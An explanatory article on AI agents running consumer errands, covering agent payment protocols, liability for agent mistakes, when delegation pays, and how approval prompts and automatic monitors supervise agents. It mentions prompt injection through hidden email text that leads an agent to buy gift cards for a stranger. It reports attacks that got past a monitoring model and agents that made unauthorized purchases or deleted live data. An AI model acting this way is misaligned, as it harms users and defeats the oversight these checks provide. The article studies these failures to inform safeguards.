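The airline first has to tell a legitimate agent from a scraper or a fraudster's program. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests with a secret digital key. The airline checks each signature against a public key in a directory. The signature covers the airline's web address and the time, so a thief who copies it can't use it at another shop or a week later. It also shows whether the request is for browsing or payment.

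A valid signature proves that a request came from someone with an approved agent's key, but not that the agent is doing what its user asked. If hidden text in an email gets the agent to buy gift cards for a stranger, the signature on that request is still valid.

Next, the airline and the bank need evidence that the parent authorized the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides this with signed statements called mandates. If the parent is available, the airline signs an offer with the exact flights and price. She approves it on her phone, which adds her signature and creates a cart mandate. If anyone changes the price or the date afterwards, the signatures no longer match the offer.

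If she would rather not be asked, she can sign an intent mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as four seats to her destination tomorrow for at most $1,600. The agent can then buy anything that meets the conditions.

The cart mandate is good evidence that the parent approved those particular flights, but it doesn't prove that she noticed the nine-hour layover. The intent mandate proves less, because an itinerary with two changes and a midnight arrival would satisfy it too. A mandate can contain only the needs that somebody has stated, and the simulated customers in Visa's shopping test withheld some of theirs.

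The parent also wants to limit how much she can lose. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives the agent a token in place of her card number. The token is linked to a registered agent and to the permissions the cardholder has set, so a thief can't use it as an ordinary card number. Visa offers similar tokens. If the parent has set a $1,600 limit and the agent tries to spend $2,000, the payment can be declined.

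A spending limit is perhaps the most dependable of these safeguards because it works even if nobody has checked the purchase. But it only caps the cost of an error. The agent could spend the full $1,600 on flights for the wrong day without the payment system flagging anything unusual. A tight limit reduces the possible loss but makes the agent more likely to miss the last affordable seats.

If the parent disputes the charge, her bank has to find out what happened. AP2 includes a payment mandate, which shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The bank can compare the purchase with this mandate and the others. The record supports the parent if she authorized $1,600 and the agent spent $2,000, but it supports the airline if the agent bought poor flights that met her conditions.

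Better records may make it harder for users to recover their money when an agent buys something that doesn't meet their needs. If a user signed an instruction that left those needs out, it would be evidence against the user. In Visa's test, the agent made this mistake in more than half of the failed runs, or over a fifth of all runs.

These schemes help only if the shop, the bank and the agent's maker all support a compatible one. Roberts reports that Visa and Mastercard were still educating merchants and building tools in November 2026. The schemes also can't make a shop accept an agent, and reliable identification would make it easier for Amazon to refuse every outside agent if it wanted to.

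### Who pays for a mistake

If the agent misreads a date and buys four seats for the wrong Tuesday, the airline has still supplied what the agent ordered. The loss therefore falls first on the parent, who has to show why someone else should bear it.

A parent who told an AI agent to buy tickets and gave it her card would probably struggle to argue that there was no contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which it defines as programs that act without a person reviewing each step. That definition seems to include modern AI agents. Two such programs can form a valid contract even if no person knew what they were doing. An electronic record still has to be attributable to the person it binds, but the parent would find that hard to deny because she gave the agent both the instruction and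 the card.

The act does let an individual cancel a transaction if she makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She has to report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. This could help someone who typed 100 instead of 10 on a site with no review page.

The rule fits the parent's case badly because the agent, not the parent, made the error, and most airline sites show the date before payment. The act leaves other cases to the ordinary law of mistake, under which a buyer can rarely cancel because of an error on her own side. She would usually have to show that the airline knew or should have known about the error, or that holding her to the deal would be unconscionable.

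Mandates could strengthen her position. An order for four seats next Tuesday doesn't look like a mistake to an airline. But if the airline had also received a signed instruction to buy seats for tomorrow, she could argue that it should have noticed the difference. Courts haven't settled whether a seller has to read such an instruction, and CNBC reports that some shops have added terms disclaiming liability for AI-driven purchases that go wrong.

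Ordinary cancellation rights may be more useful than any argument about AI. US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to allow free cancellation within that time, if the customer books at least a week before departure. If the flight booked for the wrong Tuesday is ten days away and the parent notices the mistake that evening, she may lose nothing, but the rule doesn't cover a flight the next day. European consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover plane tickets or hotel rooms for fixed dates.

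Card rules protect people mainly against theft and sellers who don't deliver. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit, and the parent gave her agent authority to buy tickets. She can dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the airline booked the date the agent chose.

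Liability is harder to settle when an agent is hijacked. If a planted instruction makes the agent buy gift cards for a stranger, the parent can argue that the attacker had no authority to use her card. The bank can reply that she gave the card to the agent, which then made the payment. The bank might also cite the Ninth Circuit's description of an agent as a tool, since people are usually responsible for what they do with their tools. But that holding covered only access under anti-hacking law, and the card rules were written for people, not for programs that strangers can mislead.

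The law is clearer when the error comes from the seller's own AI. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The actual policy, on another page of Air Canada's site, didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund him.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

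*Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's own chatbot. The decision would help the parent if the airline's chatbot had given her the wrong date. If the chatbot had given the wrong date to her agent instead, she would have to show that the agent's reliance on it counted as her own. If her agent misread a correct date, the decision gives her no claim against the airline.

The parent's remaining option is to seek compensation from the agent's maker. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The parent would still have to show that the maker was at fault and that the fault caused her loss, and the terms she accepted may limit what she can recover. Suing would also usually cost more than the four plane tickets did.

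The European Union's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A consumer harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the rules cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, not purely financial losses. Someone whose agent deleted the only copies of her family photos might have a claim under these rules, but someone whose agent bought the wrong plane tickets would not.

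## What users allow agents to do

When an agent buys the wrong plane tickets, its user usually bears the loss. So even if the airline accepts agents, she has to decide whether the booking is worth delegating. That depends on how much time the agent saves her, how long she spends checking its work and how much its mistakes cost.

### When delegating pays

As a rough rule, delegating pays if

w(t − s) > pL

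where w is the value of an hour of the user's time, t the time the errand would take her, s the time she spends instructing the agent and checking its work, p the chance of an error that she doesn't catch, and L the cost of that error.

Some errands are so short that an agent can save the user little time. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says customers take a median of 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). At $30 an hour, 50 seconds are worth about $0.42. Suppose a mistake costs $50, because the car goes to the wrong address and the user has to take a taxi. A 1% chance of that mistake costs her $0.50 on average, so delegating isn't worth it even if instructing the agent takes no time.

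A quick check helps. Suppose she spends 20 seconds telling the agent where she is going and 10 seconds checking the ride before the agent orders it, and the check catches 80% of mistakes. She saves 20 seconds, worth $0.17, and her expected loss falls to $0.10, so she gains seven cents per ride. If connecting the agent to her Uber account takes five minutes, she needs nearly 40 rides to make up for that time.

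The table applies the same rule to other tasks. Apart from Uber's two medians, the times and costs are illustrative. The last column gives the rate of uncaught errors above which delegating stops being worthwhile.

| Task | Time to do it yourself | Time to instruct and check | Value of time saved | Cost of an uncaught error | Break-even error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order a ride | 50 seconds | 30 seconds | $0.17 | $50 | 0.3% |
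| Order a meal | 90 seconds | 45 seconds | $0.38 | $40 | 0.9% |
| Rebook a family's flight | 90 minutes | 10 minutes | $40 | $1,600 | 2.5% |
| Compare fares without buying | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | $27.50 | $100 | 28% |
| Fix a bug in a sandbox | 2 hours | 20 minutes | $50 | $100 | 50% |

The figure for the bug applies only if a reviewer finds the error before customers do. A faulty payment system that reaches customers could cost far more than a plane ticket.

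Users also rarely know an agent's error rate, and the lower the rate they require, the longer it takes to confirm. An agent that failed half the time would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so a developer who sees five successes can be fairly sure that it beats the break-even rate for bugs. To be equally sure that an agent gets fewer than 2.5% of flight bookings wrong, the parent would need to see well over 100 flawless bookings. Few people rebook that many flights in a lifetime, so she has to rely on published tests, other people's experience or the company's reputation. The agent's maker could also reduce her loss by promising to refund bad bookings.

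Besides saving time, delegation can help people who can't easily use a touch screen or who put off paperwork for months. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) relays an example from OpenAI's launch of dots, in which an early tester's agent noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. This saved him a few minutes of typing, but the main benefit was a payment he might never have requested.

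### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is one of the few large studies of how much freedom people give agents. It draws on two datasets. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The sample covers many kinds of agents, but Anthropic could only study each call separately. The second comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, though nearly all of them were software work.

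Claude itself labeled the API calls, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. Four results stand out:

- Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.
- 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
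- 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.
- Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

Coding's share would probably be smaller if Anthropic had counted tasks instead of calls. Fixing a bug may involve hundreds of edits and test runs, and each counts as a call. If coding tasks used ten times as many calls as other tasks on average, coding could make up half of all calls but about 9% of tasks.

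The 0.8% figure is reassuring about how people used agents then, but it is little help in judging the risk of errands. Most of the calls in any task just read something or make a small change. If an agent needs 60 calls to book a family's flight and only the payment is final, fewer than 2% of its calls are irreversible, but the family still can't get its money back.

In Claude Code, people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often. People with around ten sessions behind them interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

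Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This seems plausible, but the figures don't track a fixed group of people over time. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use the agent that much may have trusted it more from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

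On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and only 11% of its stops were to request approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

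Anthropic thinks that even programmers used less autonomy than the models could handle. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and improvements to the product also mattered. If habit limits how much people delegate in coding, where they can run the tests themselves, it probably limits them more when they delegate errands.

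The study covers only one provider, and Claude's labels may be wrong. In manual checks, Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is an upper bound. On the other hand, companies that build on Claude may have people review the work later, in steps that Anthropic can't see. The data also don't show which actions were live and which were tests, and many of the riskiest were probably security evaluations.

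Newer data cover only coding. A later study by Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default settings, because an automatic check has replaced most requests for approval. The mix of work on the API may have changed a lot since February, especially with the arrival of always-on personal agents.

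### Four rides in a week

So far, hardly anyone uses those agents to book rides, food deliveries or lodging. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told analysts on 4 November 2026 that agents had booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween. Uber handled 320 million rides and deliveries that week, so agents accounted for about one order in 635,000. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, reported "maybe several hundred orders in total" since agents began using the service. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number of bookings through Muse and another agent, Instinct, "very non-material" compared with nearly half a million bookings a day.

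The companies may have missed some orders, because an agent that uses a customer's login in an ordinary browser can look like the customer. Amazon made this complaint about Muse. But even if the true number at Uber were a thousand times higher, agents would account for less than 0.2% of orders. Blocking doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low numbers either, since Osmonbekov reports that the three companies aren't shutting outside agents out.

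Khosrowshahi thinks customers have no reason to delegate an order that takes them a minute. The delegation rule supports him. It also fits the gap between Uber's 500 deliveries and four rides, because ordering a meal takes longer than booking a ride, and a weekly grocery order takes longer still. A 40-second difference cannot explain the whole gap, but with so few orders, a handful of enthusiasts could account for much of it.

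Some customers seem willing to let AI do the tedious part of a large order if they can check the basket before paying. Uber Eats's Cart Assistance tool fills a basket from a photo of a handwritten list or a recipe, and Khosrowshahi said these baskets are about twice as large as average. That doesn't prove the tool makes people buy more, because people with long lists have the most reason to use it.

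Chesky's explanation for Airbnb is that people enjoy choosing. He said that 80% of travelers like researching their trips, and that they want to look at photos, compare homes and decide with their companions. If so, an agent that saves an evening of browsing may take away something the customer wanted. Chesky has a commercial interest in this argument, because Airbnb plans to begin rolling out its own travel agent early next year. The argument also applies much better to choosing a holiday than to rebooking a cancelled flight.

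Distrust is another common explanation. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, which sells customer service software, told Osmonbekov that shoppers want to know where, how and why an agent will use their card details. They have good reason to worry, because agents can follow planted instructions and have deleted people's data. But distrust alone doesn't explain four rides well. A wrong pickup is a fairly minor risk, and people who wouldn't trust an agent with their savings might still let one call a car. Distrust probably matters more for flights and bank accounts, where an agent would also save more time.

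Finally, the agents are new. By Halloween, Muse had been out for less than eight weeks and dots for less than five. Muse launched only for US adults. Keverenge reports that OpenAI was gradually releasing dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans, and only in some markets. Most of Uber's customers therefore couldn't have used either agent at the time. But new products can spread quickly. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

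Short tasks and newness together seem to best explain the Uber figures. If newness is the main cause, agents' ride bookings should rise steeply as more people get access. If the main cause is that an agent saves too little effort on such a short task, ride bookings will stay rare while agents take on more grocery shopping and paperwork. An agent that arranges a whole evening out could change this, because it would order the car as part of the larger errand, with no extra effort from the user.

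### Why people stop reading approval prompts

A user who doesn't fully trust an agent can make it ask before it acts. An approval prompt shows the proposed action and asks the user to approve or reject it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the strictest common version, in which Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

Each approval prompt interrupts the user, and most of the actions are harmless. After approving fifty harmless commands in a row, she may approve the next without reading it, a problem engineers call approval fatigue. If the agent asks less often, she may pay more attention to each request, but the agent will take some dangerous actions without asking her.

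Users approve nearly all of the permission requests they get from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts, and by August the company put the figure at 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week, the command-line version of Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched approvals off from the start.

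A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of the commands were safe, careful users would approve 97% of them. The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

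Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers added very little to the automatic check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have kept every interruption for human approval.

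The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Anthropic was also testing its own product, just as it was making auto mode the default. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout.

The decline also helps show what prompting users less often could achieve. Suppose an agent asks about only the riskiest tenth of its actions, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones. If users catch 17% of those, they stop about 15% of all dangerous actions. That is three times the share they would stop late in a session full of prompts, but it is still very small, so users would also need to understand what they are approving.

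Browser warnings had the same problem long before agents. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of 25.4 million warnings, in which people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. Whether people heed a warning evidently depends heavily on its design and the situation in which it appears.

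Users' scrutiny also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind, so 39% isn't an error rate, but people are clearly reading the plans. A personal agent could therefore ask the parent for approval once, just before payment, and show her the passengers' names, the dates, the total price and the refund terms. She can also judge an itinerary better than most people can judge a shell command, because she knows where she wants to go.

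### Letting another model approve

Many programmers had already stopped relying on permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they effectively allowed anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic was therefore choosing partly between an automatic check and no check.

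In auto mode, the second model tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions and would be far lower in ordinary use.

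The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with invented attacks for two weeks. At first, the attacks got past the check 12% of the time. After Anthropic gave the check more information about the user's code and who could see it, the rate fell to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Kiro's version runs actions that a model judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user about the rest. In a week of testing inside Amazon, users' own permission rules settled around 70% of actions, and the model reviewed the other 30%. It referred about 2% of the reviewed actions to a person, or roughly six in every 1,000 actions overall.

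Automatic approval is spreading beyond code. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several subscription plans. But the test results above are all for Claude Code, and an automatic check may be less useful for errands. It can detect a command that deletes a database, but it needs the family's intended date to detect that four valid tickets are for the wrong Tuesday.

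### How dots decide when to ask

OpenAI combines several of these methods in its dots. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules, which the user can write, and a separate check before a dot acts. Keverenge reports that dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions.

Each method suits a different kind of decision. Suppose the parent writes a rule that her dot may reply to the airline but must ask before it spends money. The rule settles a choice she can make in advance, so the dot doesn't have to ask about every email. The separate check could catch an action that breaks the rule or goes beyond her request. The request for approval lets her judge what nobody wrote down, such as whether a nine-hour layover is acceptable.

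An approval rule that is too broad effectively turns approvals off, and the same misleading email may fool both the agent and the model that checks it.

Dots also look for useful work when nobody has given them any. Reynar quotes OpenAI as calling this "proactive research" and explains that dots use read-only tools for it. A read-only tool can look at an inbox but can't delete or send anything. This restriction is sensible because the user never asked for the work and may not be watching.

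The forgotten invoice shows the arrangement at its best. The dot found the problem and prepared the invoice without bothering the user, then asked him one question. He could easily answer it because he knew whether he had done the work and what the publication owed him. He might have given up on the dot if it had asked before opening each email. If it had sent the invoice without asking, it could have billed a client who had already paid.

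It is harder to judge how well dots' protections work on ordinary errands. In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra still made some unauthorized transactions with the confirmation policy on. Those tests covered the model and its instructions, but a separate check should stop some of the remaining mistakes. An experiment like Anthropic's, using wrong purchases instead of dangerous commands, would measure how many it stops.

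### What people say they would delegate

Survey results on people's willingness to rely on AI vary widely with the question. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 US adults and found that 73% would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day activities. Pew is funded mainly by a charitable trust and doesn't sell AI agents. But "at least a little" could mean suggesting a recipe, so the result doesn't show how many would give an agent their credit card.

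A larger survey found more caution. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, though 66% used AI regularly. KPMG, which helped pay for the study, sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in showing that companies need help to earn trust. Chesky's figure, that 80% of travelers like researching their trips, likewise supports Airbnb's business plans. Such interests can influence which questions a company pays to ask and which answers it publicizes, even when the results are true.

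All of these questions are broader than whether someone would let an agent buy something. The Pew and Melbourne surveys also predate Muse and dots, so they can't show whether people's willingness to delegate has changed since.

People's use of AI also differs from their stated trust in it, in both directions. In the Melbourne survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, while only 46% of people were willing to trust it. Programmers who switch off permission checks may also doubt the agent but find the interruptions worse. For errands, people seem to use AI less than they say they would. Most of Pew's respondents were open to some help from AI, yet agents placed only about one in 635,000 of Uber's orders.

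Delegation may depend on effort as well as trust, which would help explain these differences. People skip checks even on systems they distrust because skipping a check saves work immediately. Before a personal agent saves any work, the user has to connect accounts, set rules and learn which errands it handles well. Someone who trusts the agent completely may still order her own car because that takes only 50 seconds.

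Surveys would be more informative if they asked what people had delegated: how many purchases an agent made for them last month, how much they let it spend without asking, and whether they checked the results. Companies that make coding agents can already answer similar questions from their logs. For personal agents, a shop's records show the order but usually not how long the customer spent checking it, and the agent's maker may never learn that the customer returned the goods.
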